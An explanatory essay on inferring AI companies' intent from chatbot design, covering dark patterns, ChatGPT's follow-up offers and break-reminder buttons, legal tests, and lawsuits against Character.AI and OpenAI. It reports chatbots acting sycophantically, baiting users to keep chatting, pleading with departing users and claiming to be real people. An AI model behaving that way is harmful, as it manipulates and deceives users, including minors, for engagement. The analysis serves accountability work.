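# Reading AI Companies' Intent from Product Design Rather than Stated Commitments

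## What a product's design can and cannot say about its maker

An AI company's stated commitments are the promises, policies and descriptions of aims it publishes. Auditors, journalists and regulators compare these with design evidence, which is the features of the shipped product, such as which settings are on by default, how many steps it takes to cancel, and how a chatbot ends its answers. From this evidence they infer developer intent, meaning what the people who control the product aimed at, knew about or accepted when they chose its design.

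OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made one such commitment in August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The settings of the ChatGPT mobile app include a slider for follow-up suggestions. A TechRadar editor went looking for a way to stop such suggestions after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The editor had asked about heart valve replacement and got a full answer, which ended with offers of more, including a list of famous people who had had the operation ("there are quite a few"). The editor then spent half an hour reading about celebrities, and concluded in *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* that the offers had less to do with helping than with keeping people in the conversation.

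Strictly speaking, the sentence and the slider are compatible. An offer of further information can hold someone's attention and also be a good use of it, and OpenAI lets people switch the suggestions off, at least on a phone (the editor found no slider on the web). But in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The offers at the end of replies could plausibly raise both this measure and the one the company disclaims.

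Outsiders look at design because they have little else to go on. A company can easily publish a statement of its aims while keeping private the figures that would test it. A feature takes engineering time and reaches every user, and anyone with a phone can record it. In *How Does Design Impact Our Experience of Technology?*, written for the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, Furlong states the working assumption that a platform's design often reflects its company's goals. "Often" leaves room for exceptions. Furlong also points out that users cannot see every design choice, such as the selection of training data and the fine-tuning of a model (further training that adjusts its behaviour). Such hidden choices make up a large part of a chatbot's design.

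### The vocabulary

A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that OpenAI may use conversations on ChatGPT's personal plans to train its models unless the user switches this off, but by default does not train on conversations from its business plans.

Friction is the steps, delays or effort that a design puts between a user and an action. The same ChatGPT setting once had much more of it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which people who wanted to keep their chats out of training could either give up their chat history or find a request hidden in a page of frequently asked questions. None of the participants managed the second option. The control is now a toggle in the settings menu, so the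 friction has fallen, but the default on personal plans still favours sharing. Friction can also protect people. Furlong counts an extra step before resharing a post as a safety measure.

The term dark pattern needs more care because researchers have used it in incompatible ways. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) collected 19 definitions from academic papers, bills and agency reports, and eight of those definitions required the designer to have acted intentionally. From the standpoint of individual welfare, the paper defines a dark pattern as any interface that modifies the choice architecture (how a product arranges and presents the user's options) to benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare. One of its examples is the clothing company Savage X Fenty, which let people sign up for a membership online but made them phone to cancel.

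This definition applies whatever the designer intended. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) make this explicit when they adopt it in *Playing Games with My Heart*, an audit of companion apps led from Trinity College Dublin. An outside auditor can therefore record a dark pattern without guessing at anyone's state of mind, but finding one does not establish that somebody meant to exploit users, or even noticed the effect. Mathur and colleagues concede that the definition is also hard to apply because it needs a baseline for the user's welfare, and people's preferences differ, change and are hard to measure. They offer it as one of four ways to judge an interface, alongside the interface's effects on society at large, on the goals of regulation and on the user's autonomy.

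Anthropomorphic features make software seem human. A familiar example is the typing bubble that appears while a chatbot prepares its reply. The companion app Replika has a more elaborate one, a diary of what the user's character "did" and "thought" while the user was away. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), realistic voices, named personas and emotional language can lead people to trust a system more, overshare, or rely on it too much.

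Other terms describe what happens inside the company. Suppose a firm wants to know whether its chatbot should end each answer with an offer. It runs an A/B test, in which half the users get the offer, half don't, and the firm compares what the two groups do. It might compare retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If retention decides which version ships, then retention is the firm's optimisation target.

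An employee can write the offer into the system prompt, the instructions the company gives the chatbot before the user's conversation begins, with a line such as "suggest a next step". The offer can also arise in training, which pushes the model to raise a score, called a reward signal, that stands in for what the company wants. This score often draws on users' thumbs-up ratings. People like pleasant answers, so a model that learns from these ratings may become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It may praise a hopeless business plan, for example, even though nobody at the company asked for praise. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post that an update earlier that year had made its model "too agreeable", and that it had since changed how it used feedback.

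These routes are hard to tell apart from the outside, and even the product's labels can be misleading. In an earlier TechRadar column, *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, the same editor switched off a setting called "Show follow up suggestions in chats", but the closing questions continued, so the setting apparently did not control them. They stopped only when the editor added a written instruction never to end a response with a question.

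### Who examines designs, and why

To compare popular companion apps, Rauh and colleagues used five of them in November 2025, following the same script in each. They counted 58 anthropomorphic features in Paradot and 18 in its competitor Linky, and found default settings in all five apps that take time, money or privacy from users. Because the script was the same, the counts can be compared across apps, but they give trivial and serious instances equal weight.

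It is easy to move from counting dark patterns to making claims about their purpose. The Dublin team used a definition that ignores intent, yet in their summary they describe the patterns as "aimed at" increasing monetisation and engagement. They may well be right. They found 15 patterns on the subscription pages and another 20 in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps, and it would be odd if nobody had been thinking about revenue. But that is a further inference, based on where the patterns appear and who profits from them.

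A journalist wants to know who chose a feature, when, and what they expected it to do. The TechRadar column on follow-up offers only raises a suspicion, which the columnist presents as a personal conviction. Going further would require people or documents from inside the company.

Regulators look for a violation, or for something they can order a company to change. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Mathur and colleagues, the FTC judges deception by whether a practice would leave a typical consumer with a false impression. It can also act against a practice that deceives nobody if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Neither test depends on motive, though some other legal tests do. A rule that requires price disclosure or a cooling-off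 period after a purchase also has to specify what the company must change, so a regulator may care more about exactly what is on the screen than about how the company came to approve it.

### From bridges to chatbots

People read values from made things before software existed. The best-known statement of the idea is by the philosopher Langdon Winner. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argues that technical objects can embody particular arrangements of power. Its leading example is some two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for twelve-foot buses. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who had the overpasses built, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep buses off the parkways, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport.

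A less famous example in the same essay is better evidence. In the mid-1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for a Chicago foundry. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time the skilled workers' union was gone. The machines' failure at their stated purpose raises the question of what else they were for, but nobody could have found the answer by studying the machines. It comes from the historical record, in McCormick's own remark about wanting to "weed out the bad element among the men".

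Winner thought that a design could do harm without anyone intending it. Winner attributed buildings and buses that shut out disabled people more to long neglect than to anyone's active intention. The mechanical tomato harvester helped cut the number of Californian tomato growers from about four thousand to six hundred in roughly a decade, but as far as Winner knew, no one had claimed that this was the result of a plot.

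The designer Harry Brignull applied the idea to screens in 2010, when he set up darkpatterns.org and gave the name "dark patterns" to tricks that lead people to buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Naming the tricks allowed researchers to count them. One 2019 survey that Mathur and colleagues cite found 1,800 dark patterns on shopping sites. More than 40 per cent of the countdown timers in the survey either restarted when they ran out or had no effect on the advertised offer.

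Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed research on harmful interface design in AI systems and found 27 relevant articles, which covered familiar dark patterns, human-like cues and the removal of friction that might give people pause. They left designers' intentions out of their analysis, partly because intentions are hard to discern. This is even harder with chatbots, because much of what the user sees is text that a model generates on the spot. Of the 171 anthropomorphic features in the Dublin audit, 67 belonged to the interface and 84 to the model's output. For the other 20, the auditors could not tell how much the interface and the model each contributed. Somebody drew the typing bubble, but it may be that nobody wrote the sentence in which a chatbot says it is lonely. People at the company still chose how to train the model and decided to release it.

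### One feature, several possible aims

Winner's bridges have since become a standard warning about this kind of inference. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story rested on two interviews in Caro's book, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured the bridges decades later. Joerges offered two other explanations for the bridges' height. Trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles were banned from parkways across the country, with one apparent exception near Washington, so there was little reason to build for them, and higher bridges would have cost much more. He also pointed out that people without cars could reach the beaches by other routes.

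Joerges's objection weakens the inference from height alone, because a planner with Moses's alleged motive and a planner following the usual rules on a budget would both have built low bridges. But it does not clear Moses. Someone who wanted buses kept out for good might have wanted both a ban and low bridges, since a ban is easier to repeal than two hundred bridges are to raise, and the engineer did report an instruction to build low.

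A design's effects can also change after it is built. Latour (2004), in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, describes a Paris apartment building with a comfortable lift for the owners and a steep back staircase to the sixth floor. The architects meant the staircase for servants, but students now live in the attic rooms, so the building discriminates against people the architects never had in mind. Latour concludes that it is always difficult "to read the intention of a designer out of a design". Software is far easier to rebuild than a staircase, so a company that leaves a harmful feature in place for years can less easily excuse it as inherited. The company may still have first chosen the feature for some other purpose.

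ChatGPT's closing offers have the same ambiguity. The list under the heart valve answer included the celebrities, but also the risks of the operation and the survival rates, which a patient might badly want to know and not think to ask about. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted longer conversations, or wanted to help people who did not know what to ask next. An A/B test may have favoured whichever version brought more people back, or raters may have liked answers that ended with an offer. In either case, the teasing tone could have emerged without anyone intending it, though people may have known about it and let it through.

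OpenAI's later changes to its models do not settle the matter either. On 16 March 2026 the company updated one model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and in May it replaced that model with one that asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI could have made these changes to correct an unintended result of training or to drop a deliberate device that had begun to annoy its customers, and it does not explain in the notes how the phrasing had got there.

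## Deciding which kind of intent has to be shown

OpenAI's release notes don't establish whether anyone wanted ChatGPT's teasing phrases, but an investigator may not need to know. A critic of a feature could be claiming that the company aimed at an effect (purpose), that it knew of the effect and carried on (knowledge), or only that it built something that has the effect. The last claim doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and much consumer law requires only proof of effect.

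### A chatbot that discourages goodbyes

Imagine a companion app whose main character, when a user types that she is going to bed, replies that it will be lonely or that it was just about to tell her a secret.

An auditor needs only the product and some users to show the effect. The auditor can establish the behaviour by opening new accounts, typing the same goodbye many times and counting how often the character resists. Showing how this affects people also requires comparing users who meet the clingy character with users who get a plain "good night", to see which group stays longer and which feels worse.

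To show knowledge, an investigator has to prove that information about the effect reached the company, and when. It may have arrived through complaints to the help desk, a newspaper story or the company's own test results. An outsider can create some of this evidence by writing to the company and keeping a dated copy, although a letter in a support inbox does not prove that anyone with power over the design read it. Acceptance requires more than knowledge. A company that learned of the effect last week and is now testing a fix knows about it but has not accepted it. A company accepts the effect when it decides to leave the character as it is, or stays silent long enough that the silence amounts to that decision.

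Purpose is harder to show, because the company must have chosen the behaviour in order to keep people talking. A line in the system prompt telling the character to give departing users a reason to stay would come close to proving it. Without a document like that, an investigator would have to rule out an innocent explanation. The model may have learned the behaviour from romantic fiction, where lovers hate to part, and users may have given the clingy replies a thumbs-up.

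The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a test for such cases in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he compares a bomber who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy with one who bombs a munitions factory and expects the same deaths. Both foresee the deaths, but only the first has a reason to change course if the civilians move away. For the companion app, the equivalent question is what the team does when the pleading stops prolonging conversations. If the team rewrites the goodbyes until conversations lengthen again, it was aiming at longer conversations, because a team that just wanted a warmer character would have no reason to bother. The difference could show up in records of A/B tests, but not in a single version of the product.

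The investigator should state the company's aim narrowly. A company can want longer conversations without wanting users to lose sleep or feel guilty, so proving that it aimed to hold their attention doesn't prove that it aimed to harm them.

### Whose intent counts

Suppose the app's growth lead wrote the pleading goodbyes to lift retention. A safety researcher objected by email, but the head of product approved the goodbyes because fans of the character had asked for more emotion. The obvious choice is to examine the intent of the person with the authority to ship. On that approach, the growth lead's aim counts only if the head of product shared it or had left the decision to the growth lead. The researcher's email is good evidence of knowledge if the head of product read it, but it is no evidence of an aim.

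Sometimes, though, no single person decides. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations can have aims of their own, partly on the basis of a puzzle about voting. In an example adapted from theirs, three managers agree to ship the goodbyes if they lift retention and do no harm. Ana believes both conditions are met. Ben believes the goodbyes lift retention but do harm. Carla believes they are harmless but won't lift retention. A direct vote on whether to ship fails two to one. But if the managers vote on each condition separately, both conditions pass two to one and the goodbyes ship, even though Ben and Carla each believe they shouldn't.

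List and Pettit conclude that a group trying to stay consistent will sometimes hold a position most of its members reject. The group is nothing more than its members and how they organise themselves, but polling them one question at a time does not reveal its attitudes.

Manuel Velasquez, in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), defends the opposing view that only individuals have intentions. On this view, saying that a company wants something is a figure of speech, and blaming the company can draw attention away from the people responsible. An individualist would point out that Ana, Ben and Carla each chose to go along with the voting rule, and that whoever proposed it may have known how the vote would turn out.

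An investigator can mostly leave this dispute unsettled, because both sides would want the same evidence. If a company ships whatever raises retention, List and Pettit could call retention the company's aim, while Velasquez would look for the executive who set that rule. Either way, the investigator needs to find the launch rule and the names of the people who wrote it or could have overruled it.

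US courts have split over the related question of whether a company knows something when its employees each know only part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at a time by using several smaller cheques, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge this way in a case about false claims for public money.

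In the companion app's case, a support agent might know that teenagers complain they can't log off, while an analyst knows that teenagers' use after midnight has doubled. If nobody has put the two facts together, the company knows of the problem under the 1987 approach but not under the 2010 one. Pooling what employees separately know can add up to knowledge of a problem, but it is hard to see how pooling their unrelated aims could add up to a plan.

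### What the legal tests require

The main legal tests in the United States and the European Union ask for different things, and some of them barely reach chatbots.

| Test | Operative words | What an investigator must show | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception (1983 policy statement) | "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" | Likely effect, on a point that matters to consumers | Yes |
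| FTC unfairness (section 5(n) of the FTC Act) | "substantial injury to consumers which is not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" | Actual or likely effect, not outweighed by benefits | Yes |
| California privacy regulation, section 7004 | Intent is "not determinative" but "a factor to be considered" | Effect; knowledge strengthens the case | Only for privacy requests and consent |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 and recital 67 | "deceives or manipulates"; "either on purpose or in effect" | Purpose or effect | Only on online platforms |
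| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | Purpose or effect, plus a prohibited technique and actual or likely significant harm | Yes |
| Negligent design (California jury instructions) | "a foreseeable risk of harm" | Harm that a reasonably careful designer would have avoided | Yes, though defendants contest it |
| Malice for punitive damages (California Civil Code, section 3294) | "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others" | Despicable conduct with that disregard, or intent to injure | Yes, on top of another successful claim |

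The FTC would have trouble challenging the clingy goodbyes as unfair. Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so half an hour of guilt would probably not be enough. Deception may be easier to show if the character claims to be lonely and the company markets the app to children, because the FTC then considers how a reasonable child would understand the claim. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by O'Melveny lawyers, notes that the agency opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025.

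California's section 7004 deals with intent most explicitly. An interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a user's choice, and it may still be one if the business did not intend that effect but "knows of and does not remedy" it. "Deliberate ignorance" of the effect can also count against the business, so refusing to test does not protect a company. But the rule covers only how businesses handle privacy requests and obtain consent. It would not apply to a character that begs a user to stay up late, though it might well apply if the character begs her not to go through with a request to delete her data.

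In the Digital Services Act, the phrase about purpose and effect appears in recital 67, which guides the interpretation of Article 25 but is not binding by itself. Article 25 applies to online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public at their request. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that definition. An app where users publish characters for one another has more in common with a platform, at least for that part of the service. The article also does not apply where EU consumer or data protection law already covers the practice.

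The AI Act applies directly to chatbots. Its ban on manipulation covers only systems that use either subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so the words "or the effect" in the same sentence do not make intent irrelevant. Recital 29 makes clear that the company need not have intended significant harm. A manipulative habit that emerged in training is still a hard case, because its effect may be plain while it is unclear who, if anyone, had the purpose. For the ban to cover the clingy goodbyes, they would also have to lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

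Negligence depends on what a careful designer would have foreseen, so a company can lose even if it didn't know about the harm. But to win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff also has to trace that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so a junior employee's private hope of hooking users would not be enough. A Los Angeles jury considered malice, among other questions, in the 2026 trial of Meta and YouTube.

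### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where the two men had earlier worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In May 2025, Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). A judge at that stage has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling decided which claims could go forward but did not establish any of the facts.

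The product liability claims rested on the design's effect, since strict product liability does not require the maker to have known of a defect. Garcia alleged that the app's human-like design was a defect. Characters stuttered and said "Uhm", an ellipsis imitated typing, and many characters insisted they were real people. The judge let these claims proceed insofar as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

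To hold Google liable for aiding and abetting, however, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Alleging recklessness was not enough, but she could rely on circumstantial evidence of knowledge. Garcia pointed to internal research on LaMDA's dangers and to employees' worry that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The district court found that these allegations supported a plausible inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

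The law professor Eric Goldman disputes that inference in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointing out that the concerns dated from 2021 and that Google may have believed that it or Character Technologies had since dealt with them. This is a good objection to any claim of knowledge that relies on an old warning. The investigator has to show that the warning was about this effect in this product and that it still applied when the company released it.

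All the defendants replied that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred the claims. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a commentary from the think tank AEI, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, even where the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

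It is also hard to separate the app's defects from its expression. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does, and another AEI commentary argues that the case comes down to whether a chatbot's words caused harm. The objection is weaker for some features than others. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, whereas a plea not to leave is both a design choice and something the chatbot says. The parties settled before a jury or an appeals court could decide these questions.

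### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government describes as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges purpose, knowledge and effect, sometimes within a single paragraph, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Kentucky alleges purpose when it says the design "intentionally deceives users into believing that the chatbot is a real person". The evidence it offers at that point is a set of App Store reviews from August 2024, but reviews from confused users are evidence of the design's effect rather than its purpose. The company also put a disclaimer on every chat reminding users that the character was not real, which would be odd if it wanted to fool them. Kentucky answers that the characters sometimes contradict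 the disclaimer. The company's help page, where it told users that characters are "good at pretending to be real", is better evidence of purpose, but a maker of interactive fiction could want convincing characters without wanting anyone to be deceived.

The allegations of knowledge are stronger. Kentucky says that Google had declined to release LaMDA because of safety concerns, and that Shazeer and De Freitas knew this when they left to build something similar. When asked in April 2023 why Google had held LaMDA back, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that can "say anything", and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". His answer shows that he knew of a general risk and was perhaps willing to take it, but not that he foresaw teenagers becoming attached to the characters.

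Kentucky also cites complaints that users sent to the company in March and June 2025, which could show what the company knew after launch. Outsiders cannot yet judge this part of the case because the state blacked out the content of those complaints in the public copy of the lawsuit. State law and an agreement with the company required the state to redact material from documents that the company had handed over and marked confidential.

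In Kentucky's case, state of mind matters mainly for the penalties. The state can seek an injunction against an unfair or deceptive practice without proving willfulness, but must prove it to collect civil penalties of up to $2,000 per violation. The state's complaint does not depend on a theory of group intent, because it alleges that both founders personally designed much of the underlying model and directed the staff.

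Character Technologies told *60 Minutes* in December 2025 that it had "always prioritized safety for all users". By then it had also announced limits on minors' chats. Kentucky calls the statement deceptive and says the limits are easy to evade. In May 2026 the state was still seeking an injunction, penalties and the company's profits.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns violence and self-harm, but Florida also alleges that ChatGPT consistently gives replies that prolong the conversation and suggest further topics, that OpenAI gains training data and subscriptions as a result, and that "this is purposeful".

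If a product regularly behaves in a way that benefits the company, it is fair to suspect that the company intended it, though training on users' ratings could have produced the behaviour without anyone planning it. Florida's lawyers seem to recognise this difficulty when they write of ChatGPT's friend-like manner with teenagers, "At very best this design feature is reckless, and at worst it is willful."

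To show knowledge, Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which says the model might give advice on committing crimes. Because OpenAI published the report, it is strong evidence that the company knew of that risk, but it is hardly evidence that the company knew agreeable replies would make people dependent on the product. Florida also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for a later model, GPT-4o, into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, OpenAI accepted risks that it had chosen not to measure. Florida pleads its facts, other than OpenAI's public statements, "upon information and belief", often relying on press reports.

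Florida treats Altman's intent as central, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. It also quotes an internal dissenter, Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems. Leike emailed the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, with safety third. The email is evidence that a senior employee thought so and that the board had been told, but not of why Altman approved any particular feature.

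Florida may not need to prove purpose. Its consumer law uses the same test for deception as the FTC and allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the statute, a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The design-defect claim requires no particular state of mind. Florida can try to show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. For gross negligence, the state alleges "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety, which is close to what California calls malice.

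OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press on the day of the filing, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). OpenAI had earlier said publicly that ChatGPT's goal is not to hold attention, which contradicts the allegation about purpose but does not address the claims about effect. The suit was still undecided in September, when Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggested that it would probably give other plaintiffs a playbook whether Florida won or lost.

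## Weighing one design choice as evidence

Florida argues in its complaint that OpenAI must have wanted ChatGPT to prolong conversations, since the company benefits when it does. A feature is weaker evidence of such a motive the more likely the company was to ship it for some other reason. Investigators can rarely calculate that likelihood, but they can reason about it systematically, as an example with two buttons shows.

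### The break reminder

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not aim to hold users' attention and, in the same post, announced a pop-up for people in long ChatGPT sessions. The message ends with "is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published in May 2026 by the civil liberties organisation CDT (Center for Democracy & Technology), criticises these buttons. It lists the pop-up as a case of "reduced friction", in which a designer makes one option easier to choose than another. In OpenAI's published image, "Keep chatting" is a large black button, while "This was helpful" is small text with no border, and its wording doesn't tell users that it is the option to stop chatting. 404 Media's article on the report, *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*,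 adds that users can't reply that the reminder was unhelpful or that they are taking a break for some other reason.

The best innocent reading starts from the fact that people who want a break from ChatGPT don't need a button, because they can close the app. Those who want to continue have to dismiss the pop-up first, as Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* pointed out, so the reminder adds a little friction only to staying. On this reading, "This was helpful" is a friendly way to accept the break. Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break during long*, took it to be the button that pauses the chat. The button could also have given OpenAI feedback on a new feature that it had promised to keep adjusting.

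This reading has weaknesses. The people who most need a break reminder find it hard to close the app, and the clearest button leads them back into the conversation. Feedback that can only be positive also does little to help a team improve something. But carelessness would explain both faults about as well as a wish to keep people chatting would. Streaming services and social networks already had break reminders, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) noted. YouTube's version also lets the viewer tap to keep watching, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*. Someone at OpenAI may have copied the convention and written two pleasant labels without testing them.

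### Putting numbers on it

There are now three explanations of the buttons. If the aim was retention, whoever approved them wanted the reminder to reduce use of ChatGPT as little as possible. If the aim was wellbeing, that person wanted people to stop when they had had enough and chose the labels to help them do it. If the reminder was an untested gesture, that person wanted ChatGPT to have a reminder and gave the buttons little thought. These explanations apply only to the buttons, since a safety team could have asked for the reminder and a growth team could have designed the buttons.

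Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations. For explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E, it is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

P stands for probability and the upright bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is how much more probable A seemed than B before the investigator considered the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, on the left. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, even if the feature looks sinister.

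The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that, before seeing the buttons, an investigator gives the retention aim a probability of 25 per cent, the wellbeing aim 50 per cent and the untested gesture 25 per cent. The investigator then estimates that the retention aim would lead to a pop-up with a prominent way to continue and a vague way to stop 40 per cent of the time, the wellbeing aim 10 per cent and the untested gesture 30 per cent.

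The prior odds of the retention aim against the wellbeing aim are 1 to 2 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1. The investigator thought the wellbeing aim more likely before considering the buttons, and now thinks the retention aim more likely. The prior odds of the retention aim against the untested gesture are even, but the likelihood ratio is only 4/3, so the investigator has learned very little about which of them is right. To get probabilities, the investigator multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.100, 0.050 and 0.075, and divides each product by their total. The retention aim is now the leading explanation at 44 per cent, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

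In the table, each row after the first changes one of these inputs. Each cell lists the figures for the retention aim, the wellbeing aim and the untested gesture, in that order.

| Assumption | Prior (%) | Probability of these buttons (%) | Posterior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25 / 50 / 25 | 40 / 10 / 30 | 44 / 22 / 33 |
| A well-meaning designer could easily have written these labels | 25 / 50 / 25 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 31 / 46 / 23 |
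| Careless design would rarely produce them | 25 / 50 / 25 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 57 / 29 / 14 |
| The investigator already distrusts the company | 60 / 20 / 20 | 40 / 10 / 30 | 75 / 6 / 19 |
| The investigator thinks most such features are gestures | 10 / 40 / 50 | 40 / 10 / 30 | 17 / 17 / 65 |

The probability of a retention aim ranges from 17 to 75 per cent, though the pop-up is the same in every row. The investigator who reaches 75 per cent started at 60, so most of that conclusion came from their existing view of OpenAI. Publishing the likelihood ratio and the reasons for it is therefore more useful than publishing the final probability. Readers who trust the company more or less than the investigator does can apply the ratio to their own starting point.

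Some labels are much stronger evidence. 404 Media describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users not to leave and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Perhaps only one retention-driven designer in twenty would write that second label, but it might be one in a thousand among designers who cared about users' wellbeing or weren't thinking about it. The ratio is then 50. The label is improbable under every explanation, and it is strong evidence anyway, because only the comparison matters. (Clumsy translation might account for the adverb, but hardly for the whole idea.)

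### Evidence counted twice, and evidence left out

The labels and the large black button are not independent, even once the designer's aim is known, so an auditor can't combine them by multiplying the ratios each would have by itself. If both ratios were 4, that would wrongly give 16. Pop-ups usually emphasise one option, so even a well-meaning designer who has chosen these labels may make "Keep chatting" the prominent button. Suppose that, with the labels already chosen, a retention-driven designer would do so 90 per cent of the time and a well-meaning one 75 per cent of the time. The button's ratio is then only 1.2, and the combined ratio is 4.8.

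For each new feature, the auditor should ask how probable it is given the aim and all the features already counted. Features that come from the same template, launch decision or training run often add very little evidence beyond the first. The same applies to sources. The 404 Media article and the CDT report should count as one finding about the pop-up, because the article describes the report, and the report's analysis of the pop-up was based on OpenAI's own announcement image.

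Picking out only the suspicious choices can distort the result even more. If a company intent on retention would make 30 of every 100 design choices in a way that looks suspicious, and an ordinary company 20, each suspicious choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An auditor who goes through 100 choices in one product might find 20 suspicious ones and publish the worst ten. A reader who multiplies 1.5 by itself ten times gets a combined ratio of about 58 in favour of the retention aim. But the auditor could almost certainly have found ten suspicious choices at either company, so finding ten has a ratio of about 1.

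If the auditor publishes all 100 results, the 80 unremarkable choices also count as evidence. Each has a ratio of 70/80, because a retention-driven company would make fewer of them. Multiplying all 100 ratios gives about 13 to 1 in favour of the ordinary company, assuming the choices are independent. Reporting only the other 20 choices would support the opposite conclusion about the same product.

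Joshi and colleagues began with dark patterns from earlier research, worked out which could apply to chatbots and looked for illustrations. That is a reasonable way to build a catalogue of 37 patterns, but the examples, which they describe as illustrative, are not a sample of how chatbots usually behave. In one example, a user asked about lab results and ChatGPT offered to interpret the report if the user shared it. They classify this offer as a way of extracting data at a vulnerable moment, but they also record that ChatGPT suggested leaving out the user's name and ID number. A campaigner's summary might easily omit that suggestion, although it came from the same reply and is also evidence about the company.

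### What makes a feature diagnostic

A design feature is strong evidence about a company's intent when it is much more likely under one explanation of that intent than under another. The evidence is more useful if the feature was deliberate. Someone had to write the label on a button, for example, but a model may produce a pleading sentence that nobody at the company intended. Even a deliberate label shows only that a person chose the words, and that person may not have thought about their effect.

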